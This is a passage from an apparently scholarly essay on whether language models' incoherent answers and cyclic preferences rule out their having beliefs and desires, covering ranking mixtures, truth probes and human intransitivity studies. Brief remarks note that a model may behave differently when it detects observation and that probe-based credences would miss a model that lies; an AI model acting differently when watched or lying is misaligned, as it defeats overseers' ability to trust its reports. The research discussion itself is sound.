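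A mixture of consistent rankings can explain only some cycles. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). So the probabilities of the three preferences can't add up to more than 2, however the model divides its probability among rankings. In the restaurant example they add up to exactly 2. If a model made each of these choices 90 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

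### Structural and random incoherence

Suppose that a model uses the ranking ABC with probability 0.9 and the reverse ranking, CBA, with probability 0.1. It prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.9 each, so its most likely answers are transitive. But if the software samples the three answers independently, the model sometimes departs from its usual ranking on some comparisons but not others. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and B to A, C to B and A to C with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Both sets of preferences are cycles, so cycles appear 9 per cent of the time.

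This incoherence is random, meaning it comes from sampling and disappears if the model always gives its most likely answer. The incoherence in the suspect and restaurant examples is structural, meaning it comes from the pattern of probabilities across the questions. It is certain to occur if the model always gives its most likely answer.

Lowering the temperature, which makes likelier answers likelier still, therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of cycle. If the probabilities above are those at temperature 1, cycles become this frequent at other temperatures:

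| Temperature | Three equally likely rankings | ABC at 0.9, CBA at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 19% |
| 1 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 1.2% |
| Approaching 0 | approaching 100% | approaching 0% |

A single cycle is weak evidence about which kind of incoherence a model has, because either kind can produce one. Repeating the questions is a better test. If a model with the probabilities in the right-hand column answered one question 20 times at temperature 1, the chance that most of its answers would contradict its usual ranking would be less than one in a million. For the model in the middle column, more repetitions would make the cycle clearer.

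Psychologists have long dealt with variable choices in people. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* by Kalenscher and colleagues, reanalysed that paper's data using two standards of transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that a person's majority choices be transitive. The random preference model, or mixture model, requires only that the choices could be draws from a set of consistent rankings. A person can meet this second standard while often changing her mind. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports this combination in people with damage to part of the front of the brain.

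Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that neither standard implies the other. The restaurant example meets the mixture standard but fails weak stochastic transitivity. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, has transitive majority choices. Yet no mixture of rankings fits it, because its probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, which add up to 2.2, and a mixture allows at most 2. Anyone who reports whether a model is transitive therefore has to say which standard they used.

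### Do real models mix several rankings?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for structural incoherence in seven models that anyone can download, the largest of which has about 35 billion parameters. The researchers used four sets of 50 items and had the models choose between every pair within each set. For two sets, the models answered factual questions about which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. For the other two, they chose which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers repeated each comparison with four wordings and the options in both orders.

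The researchers then asked whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the choices. On that hypothesis, each item has a fixed score, random noise changes the scores a little each time, and the model picks the item that comes out higher. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the favorite wins the more lopsided of those two contests. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than the hypothesis allows. The models still did so when the researchers looked at each wording and each order separately, so the violations didn't come merely from pooling different prompts.

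In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Many violations of the rule are milder. If A beats B and B beats C, each 90 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 70 per cent of the time, the model breaks the rule, but its majority choices don't form a cycle.

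Chawla and colleagues think that models contain something like a parliament, whose members each have a consistent ranking. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings to the models' choices, and in most cases the mixtures predicted comparisons left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. For moral questions, the rankings might reflect different values in the text and human feedback that a model learned from. For factual questions, they look more like confusion. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, with 41 per cent of the weight between them, placed it third among the 50 cities, and the ranking with the most weight placed it forty-first.

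The mixtures don't explain everything. For the runaway car, the fit put all the weight on a single ranking for Google's Gemma 4 31B, even though the model's choices broke the rule by more than one ranking plus noise would allow. Something other than a mixture of rankings must account for the excess. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the inferred rankings exist inside the models.

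Even a good fit wouldn't show that a model has several sets of values. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that noise alone can produce cycles, as with non-transitive dice. In one such set, each number appears on two faces: die A has 2, 4 and 9, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. A model whose estimates of three options varied like these dice would have cyclic majority choices, even though it valued the options equally on average. Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise is alike for every item, so their test doesn't rule this out. Every roll of the three dice also ranks them, so a mixture of rankings would fit the results perfectly.

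### Why incoherence isn't inevitable

These examples show that choosing words by probability *can* produce incoherence. To conclude that it *must*, we would have to assume at least that the model spreads its probability over rival answers, answers related questions separately, and chooses its answers according to those probabilities. A language model need not do any of these things.

#### Spread

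A model that gave Ada a probability of 0.90 and divided the rest between Ben and Cy would answer Yes about Ada and No about the others, which is consistent. The same happens whenever one suspect has more than half the probability. If one ranking has more than half the weight, the model's most likely answers all agree with it and can't form a cycle. A model that put nearly all its probability on whichever option comes first in the alphabet would still be choosing words by probability, and its preferences would be transitive.

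The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives any word a probability of exactly zero, so at any temperature above zero there is some chance of an inconsistent answer, unless the software discards unlikely words. Someone who thinks incoherent outputs rule out beliefs and desires might point to this chance, but it can be tiny. If a model follows one ranking with probability 0.9999 and the reverse ranking otherwise, three independent comparisons form a cycle about once in 10,000 attempts. Such a rare cycle matters only if having beliefs and desires requires perfect coherence.

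Spreading probability across several answers is sometimes right, though. If the evidence supports probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three suspects, a model that gave Ada 0.90 would be consistent but overconfident. The model would do better to keep its uncertainty and express it.

#### How answers follow the spread

The model could output that each suspect *probably* didn't do it and that one of them certainly did. All four statements would be correct given its credences. The contradiction arises only because a bare Yes or No doesn't distinguish a credence of 0.60 from certainty. Similarly, a model that could answer "it depends on whether you care more about price or food" would not have to rank the restaurants in a cycle. Forcing models to choose can therefore create some of the incoherence that an experiment detects.

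Even with a forced choice, text generation doesn't require a model to say Yes exactly when a claim is more likely than not. If it said Yes to any probability above 0.38, it would accuse Ada and clear the others. Experiments are needed to find out how closely models' choices follow their credences. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms: as an instruction to act above a certain probability, as a pair of penalties for different mistakes, and as a bet. The payoffs were identical, but models often needed a higher probability before they would act when the decision was a bet. The strongest models mostly didn't show this difference. So the assumption that answers follow credences may become more accurate as models improve, which would make lottery-style contradictions more likely when a question allows only Yes or No.

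#### Separate questions

If the questions come in one conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account. Kyburg describes Choh Man Teng's method of accepting whatever is probable given what one has already accepted. Suppose the model first denies that Ada did it. Ben's probability is then 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, so the model says that Ben did it and clears Cy, and its answers are now consistent. Teng's *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) gives the example of a lottery with 100 tickets and a threshold of 98/99. The method lets you pick any two tickets and conclude that both will lose, but you can't add a third, because the chance that it will lose, given that those two do, is 97/98, which is below the threshold.

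However, the answers depend on the order of the questions. If the first question is about Ben, the model clears him, and Ada's probability rises to 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62, so the model accuses her. Ada, the most likely suspect, is cleared only if the questioner asks about her first. The method removes the contradiction within each conversation, but the model can still give different answers in different conversations.

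A model can use earlier answers in its context to stay consistent, but it may also fail to use them well. To test this, Song and colleagues ran twelve models with and without a record of their ten most recent choices. They note that in earlier work, agents became less consistent and made more errors as their history grew.

#### Reasoning before answering

A model in reasoning mode could write down that exactly one suspect is guilty and that Ada is the most likely, and then answer every question on that basis. It would still choose each word by probability, but the reasoning would make its later answers consistent with one another.

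This works only if the reasoning reaches the same place each time. Suppose that in each conversation the model reasons its way to price, food or distance with equal probability, and then applies that standard perfectly. Over three separate conversations, it will still produce a cycle one time in three. The randomness has moved from the answer to the reasoning. If the model instead always settles on price, or makes all three comparisons in one piece of reasoning, the cycle disappears. (In practice, reasoning often reduces incoherence without eliminating it.)

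A model might also detect a cycle and correct it. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test in which a model, run at temperature 0, compared pairs of resources that would help it reach a goal. The researchers searched the results for cycles and counted how many the model kept and how many it rejected on reflection. Sampling can't have caused cycles at temperature 0, so a high rate of rejection would suggest that a model can repair structural incoherence once it detects it.

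#### Training

Later training can make a model more or less coherent, depending on what it rewards. In the earlier example of three questions about individual suspects, a model that answers No every time is always right about exactly two. If it answers Yes for Ada and No for the others, it is right about all three with probability 0.40 and about only one with probability 0.60, an average of 1.8 correct answers. Training that rewards each correct answer separately would therefore favour three denials, even though they contradict the model's information that one suspect is guilty. Training that rewards only a completely correct set would favour accusing Ada, because three denials are never all correct.

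Rewarding numerical forecasts avoids this conflict. Under a suitable scoring rule, a model does best on average by reporting the probabilities that the evidence supports, and those are consistent with one another. Andrews cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on how events turned out made its forecasts more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. Andrews also proposes penalising models directly for incoherence, using measures that equal zero only when a model's answers fit a single set of credences or a single utility function. Nobody has shown that training can bring such penalties to zero on every question, but reducing them would not require the model to stop choosing its words by probability.

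## Whether internal representations can be beliefs when outputs conflict

Representationalists hold that beliefs are states inside a system, so its outputs are only evidence of what it believes. A woman giving directions to the station may say "left" while pointing right and still know where it is. If something similar happens in language models, a model could have consistent beliefs even though its answers contradict one another.

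### Content and causal role

The best-known representationalists are the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, trace representationalism to Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987). On this view, a belief is an internal state with content that can be true or false and a causal role, which includes the inferences and actions it leads to. If someone needs milk and believes that the shop shuts at five, the belief leads her to leave home at half past four. Content alone doesn't make a state a belief, because imagining or hoping that the shop shuts at five has the same content but different effects. Goldstein and Levinstein add that Fodor had already required in 1975 that representations affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.

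Dretske (1981) explained content in terms of information, such as the information smoke carries about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. This seems to leave no room for false beliefs. Dretske's solution was to tie a state's content to the information it carried at the end of the system's learning period. After that, the state can occur when p is false and so misrepresent the world.

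A model's internal states can have content even if the model makes mistakes and contradicts itself, and there is good evidence that they do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark worked out the locations of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2 models.

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash has similar internal states for the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, and these correctly place the river further north. The model's answers were consistent with this when Arcuschin and colleagues asked about the river, but mostly weren't when they asked about the salt flat. Anyone who believes the river is further north should be ready to infer that the salt flat is further south. If the model's states lead to one answer but not the other, they have the right content but lack part of the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether representations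 that don't stably guide behaviour across different prompts can count as beliefs.

Language models can show the "reversal curse", in which a model learns "A is B" but fails to infer "B is A". A state that supports an inference in only one direction looks more like an association between words than a belief that A and B are the same thing.

### Coherent beliefs behind incoherent answers

A representationalist can reply that the error occurs between the belief and the answer. To answer a question, a model has to process the wording, retrieve relevant information and select a form of reply. Any of these steps can go wrong while the belief stays the same. For example, a model may represent cats as mammals and still incorrectly answer a question about them that contains two negatives.

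Contradictory answers about the river could come about in at least three ways:

- The model represents the river as further north when it gets one question and as further south when it gets the other.
- It represents the river as further north both times, but something interferes with one of the answers.
- It answers from habit, such as a tendency to say No to questions of this kind, and no representation of where the places are has any effect.

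The outputs could be identical in all three cases, so only examining the model's internal workings could show whether there is a steady belief behind them.

A steady representation is not enough for a belief, because it could be accurate without ever affecting an answer. To defend the reply, one would have to show that the representation stays the same when the answers differ and that it guides what the model does in other cases.

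### Credences from token probabilities

One way to look behind a model's answers is to examine the probabilities that produced them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use these to define a model's credence in any claim p. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed". They call this sum as(p). The sum for replies that dissent is ds(p), and the credence is

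cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model assents to a proposition p with probability 0.42, dissents with probability 0.18, and otherwise answers evasively. Its credence in p is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7. This calculation excludes the evasive answers because they are not evidence of how strongly the model believes p.

This definition allows credences to be incoherent. If the same model is equally likely to assent and dissent when the question is about not-p, its credence in not-p is 0.5, and the two credences add up to 1.2. Hofweber and colleagues count this against the model's rationality, but not against its having credences. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because he fails to meet standards of rationality that apply to him, whereas a toaster is arational because those standards don't apply to it. On this view,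 the first premise of the argument from incoherence is false, because something can have beliefs that are incoherent.

What makes a state a belief, according to Hofweber and colleagues, is that it is defective if it is false. There is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, but there is something wrong with falsely believing it. They argue that the internal states of a base model generally aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world, because their job is to help predict text. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give these states the further job of being true. (They acknowledge that human raters reward what they think is true, which may be different.)

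Once a model's states have this role, there is a reason for its credences to be coherent. The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth by adding the squares of the errors, so lower is better. Credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p score 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if p is true and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if p is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are.

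Contradictory answers are still hard to interpret, because models learn from contradictory text. A model may contradict itself because it falls short of the standards of rationality, or because it has learned to predict that text well. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training a model from scratch on text whose degree of incoherence is known. They report that in such an experiment, the model's probabilities seemed to track the incoherence in its training data.

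We can't use this way of measuring credences to find out whether a model has coherent beliefs behind incoherent answers. It removes the randomness of sampling, since a model with a credence of 0.7 may say Yes on one occasion and No on another without changing its credence. But if the probabilities behind two answers conflict, so will the credences. Hofweber and colleagues say that their method captures only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that lies. The method also avoids the problem of instability by fixing the wording of the question, so getting a different ratio from a paraphrase wouldn't change the measured credence.

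The formula also assigns a credence to anything that answers questions. A program that said Yes at random 70 per cent of the time would get a credence of 0.7 in every claim. Hofweber and colleagues assume that a system has beliefs before they measure how strong those beliefs are, so the formula can't help establish that the system has any.

### Reading truth judgements inside a model

Probes examine a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict from those activations whether each sentence is true. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the sentence true if the total exceeds some threshold. The weights define what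 researchers call a truth direction. The probe receives only the activations, so if it correctly labels sentences that weren't in its training data, the activations must carry information about truth or something closely associated with it.

A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this problem using Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. In principle, though, a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the position from that. The researchers therefore altered the activations that seemed to represent the board, and the model's predicted moves changed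 to match the altered position. This is evidence that the activations both represent the board and affect the model's predictions.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a representation of truth inside a model is enough like a belief to count as one. They think behaviour is a poor guide to what models believe. Researchers can encourage people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to their Brier scores, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

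**Accuracy.** The representation should mark true sentences as true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, such as whether Paris is in France, but not whether string theory is correct. This condition is needed because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform so well. Contradictory answers don't violate it, because the representation behind them may be accurate even though one of the answers is false. Even a representation that contradicts itself can be fairly accurate. If it marked both a sentence and its negation as true in a fifth of all such pairs and made no other mistakes, it would still be right about one sentence in each of those pairs, and so 90 per cent accurate overall.

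**Coherence.** The representation should be more or less logically consistent, or its degrees of confidence should more or less obey the rules of probability. It should also treat sentences with the same meaning alike, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". And if it covers two sentences, it should cover their combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Contradictory answers breach this condition only if the representations behind them conflict too. To find out, one would have to read the representation each time the model answers. (The condition applies to beliefs held at the same time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs need to be over time.)

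**Uniformity** requires the representation to work the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants or numbers. Contradictory answers about a river don't violate this condition, but a lack of uniformity might help explain them. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. If a model tracks the truth of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" separately, it can more easily treat both as true or both as false. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model with several separate ways of tracking truth would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that plays the role of belief.

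**Use.** The model should tend to use the representation to work out what to output, as believers use their beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. It chooses the umbrella, but when researchers alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it chooses the newspaper. This change in its choice would be evidence that the model was using the representation.

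Contradictory answers threaten this last condition most directly. If a model represents the river as further north both times but one of its answers implies the opposite, something else must have affected that answer. But the condition requires only that the model *tend* to use the representation, so it allows for lapses. Even frequent mismatches wouldn't show that the model doesn't use the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are as useful to a deceiver as to an honest person, and a liar's statements conflict with her beliefs because she uses those beliefs to decide what to say.

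Contradictory answers therefore don't by themselves show that a model's internal representations fail the conditions of accuracy, coherence or uniformity. They show that the representations fail the condition of use only if the contradictions are common and nothing else explains them. To apply the argument from incoherence, a representationalist would need evidence that the representations are incoherent or that they don't guide the model's outputs.

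### Early probes and their problems

In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) tested two of the first methods for finding such representations, from 2022 and 2023, and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes were very accurate. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes did no better even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned only to detect whether "Paris" and "capital of France" go together would fail in this way, because they also go together in a sentence that denies the connection.

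Collin Burns and colleagues searched the activations, without using labels, for a feature that marks a sentence's negation as false whenever it marks the sentence as true. But many features other than truth also meet this condition. For example, a feature that tracked what most Westerners believe might meet it.

If researchers choose a probe because its readings are consistent, those readings aren't independent evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent, since the consistency may come from the choice of probe. Probes can also wrongly suggest that a model's beliefs are incoherent. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negations, which showed that the probes were unreliable but not that the model had contradictory beliefs about penguins.

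According to Friedman and Duede, more recent work on probes suggests that researchers can overcome many of these problems. Marks and Tegmark found clearer truth directions in larger models, and they could change whether a model treated a statement as true by altering the model's activations. Lennart Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have two truth directions, one that works for sentences in general and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Friedman and Duede still see no consensus on whether models have beliefs.

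### Are internal states steadier than answers?

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested the internal states and answers of sixteen openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), uses statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Some are true, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and some are false. Others are about things the researchers invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", or come from well-known fiction.

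For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled the made-up statements as true and trained the probe again. A retraction occurs when the first probe classifies a true statement as true but the retrained one doesn't. For the behavioural test, they asked each model whether a statement was true, false or neither, and recorded its most likely answer. They then asked again with 100 made-up statements in front of the question. In this test, a retraction occurs when the model calls a true statement true the first time but not the second.

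Dies and colleagues report retractions as a share of all true statements they tested. That total includes statements that were never classified as true, which can't be retracted. The last two columns below leave those statements out and are calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Internal test | Behavioural test | Internal test, only statements first classified as true | Behavioural test, only statements first classified as true |
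|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 36.3% | 2% | 59% |
| Medical treatments | 4.5% | 27.1% | 6% | 66% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 21.4% | 47% | 53% |

Statements from fiction caused fewer retractions than made-up ones, at most 4.1 per cent in the internal test and 26.1 per cent in the behavioural test. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content most destabilises what models treat as true.

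At first sight, the figures for cities and medical treatments support the hope that a model's internal states are steadier than its answers. But the two tests change different things. In the internal test, the model's activations for each statement stay exactly the same, and only the labels that the researchers use to train the probe change. The retraction rate of 32.7 per cent for word meanings therefore doesn't show that the models' internal states changed. It suggests that made-up definitions, such as "Dostab is a scencer", produce activations similar to those for real ones, so the probe can't easily accept the first group without disturbing how it classifies the second. Nor does the rate of 2.1 per cent for cities show that a model's internal states would stay the same if its context changed. (When the researchers labelled random noise as true instead, the rate for cities was 1.8 per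 cent, almost as high.)

The behavioural results are easier to interpret. A hundred sentences about places that don't exist give a model no reason to doubt that Surat is in India, so a model that changes its answer afterwards looks unstable. The sentences may also have made some models read the question differently, for instance as being about an imaginary world.

Before any changes, the first probe classified 94 per cent of the true statements about cities as true, but the models called only 61 per cent of them true. This suggests that the activations carried information that the answers didn't reflect. However, the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the models had been given none, so the comparison favours the probe.

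For a more direct test, researchers could train a probe once and keep it fixed while they reword the questions or add misleading context, then compare its readings with the model's answers. If the readings stayed the same while the answers varied, this would be good evidence that the model's representations are more stable than its outputs.

### Do internal findings need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede doubt that even a result like this would show that a model has beliefs. They worry mainly that current probes can't distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for treating a claim as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, even if she privately doubts it. Acceptances guide behaviour, need to be fairly coherent and can concern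 any subject, so a representation of what a model accepts could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions about as well as a representation of what it believes.

We tell the two apart in people by changing their circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptances depend on what is at stake. For example, the lawyer stops treating her client as innocent when she has to decide whether to lend him money. A probe that classifies sentences from a fixed list can't detect this difference. Friedman and Duede think it would also struggle to detect fragmented beliefs, where someone draws on different beliefs in different situations. Both possibilities matter for incoherence. A model that accepted a claim in one conversation and its negation in another would contradict itself, but it needn't have contradictory beliefs, or any beliefs at all.

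Another worry is that researchers find the concepts they look for. In Othello-GPT, probes gave very different results depending on whether the researchers described the board by black and white or by whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, which would be hard to distinguish from truth in most collections of sentences.

Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers start by observing what models do in a wide range of conditions, and they draw on an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish navigate in the dark by producing weak electric fields. Scientists first studied how these fish respond to electrical signals by applying signals to the whole body. They then observed the fish hunting and learned that signals from prey affect only a small area. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a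 filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the prompts, available tools, conversation history, training, and instructions.

The best answer to Friedman and Duede is that researchers can vary all these things while using probes. They could give a model new evidence about a claim in some conversations and raise the stakes in others. If the probe's reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, the representation would behave like a belief, and if it changed with the stakes, it would behave like an acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already requires a connection with behaviour, because researchers test it by altering a representation and checking whether the output changes.

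We also can't tell from behaviour alone whether Gemini's answers about the river came from conflicting representations, from a steady representation and a slip, or from a habit of saying No. Friedman and Duede note that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and internal evidence would be especially useful then. They don't reject such evidence, but they expect it to matter less than behavioural evidence.

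Their argument does show that finding a steady representation isn't enough to explain away contradictory answers. One would also need to show that the representation explains what the model does when it answers consistently, and to identify what interferes when its answers conflict.

### Is there anything that plays the role of desire?

A model could have beliefs without wanting anything. On the representationalist view, a desire, like a belief, is an internal state with a content and a causal role. Its role, following Stalnaker's definition, is to dispose the system to act in ways that would satisfy the desire if the system's beliefs were true. So if the beliefs change and the desire stays the same, the actions should change too. A state that led to the same action whatever the system believed would be more like a reflex than a desire.

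Friedman and Duede say that researchers have rarely looked for desires inside models, but they discuss related work on intentions by the philosopher Williams, who examined two kinds of internal state. The first, the function vector, represents a task the model has picked up from a few examples and causes the model to perform it. The second appears when a model writes rhyming verse. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhyming words before it writes the line that leads up to them.

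Williams concluded that these states have some features of intentions. They can represent something abstract, concern words at least ten tokens ahead and direct the model's output towards a result. But they don't involve the kind of commitment that human intentions do. A model that has selected "hat" as its rhyme may still write a line that could also end in "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan too. Even if they are right, a state that steers a model towards a rhyme for the length of a line is very different from a lasting preference about how things should go.

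How close a model can come to having desires also depends on what desires involve. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that models have desires, list typical features of desire and require only that a system have enough of them. Someone who desires something tends to act to get it, notice information about it, think it is good and take pleasure in the prospect of it. Researchers can test whether a model acts or directs its attention in these ways, but it is much less clear how they could test for pleasure.

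Probes for desires are also harder to build than probes for beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for truth because they know independently that, for example, Paris is in France, but they have no independent record of what a model wants. They could use the model's choices as labels, but then any incoherence in the choices would carry over into the labels. Suppose a model's choices among soup, salad and pasta run in a circle, like the diner's. A probe that gives each dish a single score can't match all three choices. One of the choices might be a mistake by a model with a stable ranking, or the model might have no ranking at all.

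Researchers could test this by altering the activations behind the score for soup. If the model then chose soup more often over both salad and pasta, and put more effort into getting soup in other tasks, the score would have something like the causal role of a desire. If only one of its choices changed, it would be more plausible that the model handles each comparison separately.

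## The reply that partial coherence is enough

People contradict themselves, misjudge probabilities and change their minds when someone rewords a question, but they still have beliefs and desires. So incoherence alone can't rule out that a language model has them too. This is a parity argument because it applies the same standard to people and models.

The argument shows that incoherence alone isn't enough reason to deny that models have beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show that they have them. A sceptic could still say that models are much more incoherent than people, or that their incoherence has a different source. So the strength of the argument depends on how incoherent people are, and why.

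### How incoherent people are

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an experiment designed to make people choose in circles. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card for each gamble gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences when comparing neighbouring gambles and pick the bigger prize. But the difference in the chance between A and E is large, so he expected the same people to pick E over A. They would then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

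Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions they compared each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their earlier choices. Six of the eight made majority choices that were intransitive, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 85 per cent, C over D 80 per cent and D over E 85 per cent, but also chose E over A 85 per cent of the time.

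Almost all the students said afterwards that people's preferences are and should be transitive. One accurately described his own method, which was to take the bigger prize if the chances were close and the better chance otherwise, but he didn't think it would lead to cycles.

Psychologists still dispute how common such cycles are. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that Tversky's standard confuses intransitive preferences with changing ones. As in the earlier restaurant example, someone who switches between consistent rankings can have majority choices that form a cycle. The researchers tested whether each student's choices could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings, and only one of the eight students clearly failed.

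The student with the striking percentages was not the one who failed. Of his 100 choices across the five pairs in the cycle, 82 followed the cycle. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most four of the five preferences, so a mixture of rankings would produce at most 80 such choices on average, and the extra two could easily be luck.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and prizes adjusted for inflation. Only one student's choices were significantly inconsistent with a mixture of rankings. Tversky's explanation of the cycles is also in doubt, because Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit the kind of rules Tversky proposed.

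Human cycles therefore support the parity argument less strongly than they appear to from Tversky's figures. If a model's choices often formed cycles that no mixture of rankings could produce, its preferences would be less coherent than most people's seem to be.

The evidence that wording affects people's choices is stronger. In "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent preferred the certain option. Another group of 155 had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Only 22 per cent of them preferred the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

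If the two groups were alike, at least half the people in them would have preferred the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other. Nobody's choices between these programmes can depend only on how many people live and die if they reverse when the description changes. (The psychologist David Mandel later argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be. For those people, the two descriptions aren't equivalent.)

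People also make mistakes about probability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, mention the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Psychologists conclude that people sometimes use a shortcut that gives the wrong answer, not that they are unable to judge such probabilities. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a language model's failure on one kind of task needn't show that it lacks the underlying ability either.

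People have beliefs and desires without being perfectly coherent, so perfect coherence can't be required. But people are coherent most of the time, so their example doesn't show how much incoherence would rule out beliefs and desires.

### Cherniak's minimal rationality

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) says a creature must be somewhat rational, but not perfectly rational, to count as an agent. He gives conditions for minimal rationality in a 1986 book with the same title. An agent must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. If its beliefs become inconsistent, it must sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies.

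Some rationality is necessary because beliefs that never affected what a creature did or inferred would explain nothing about it.

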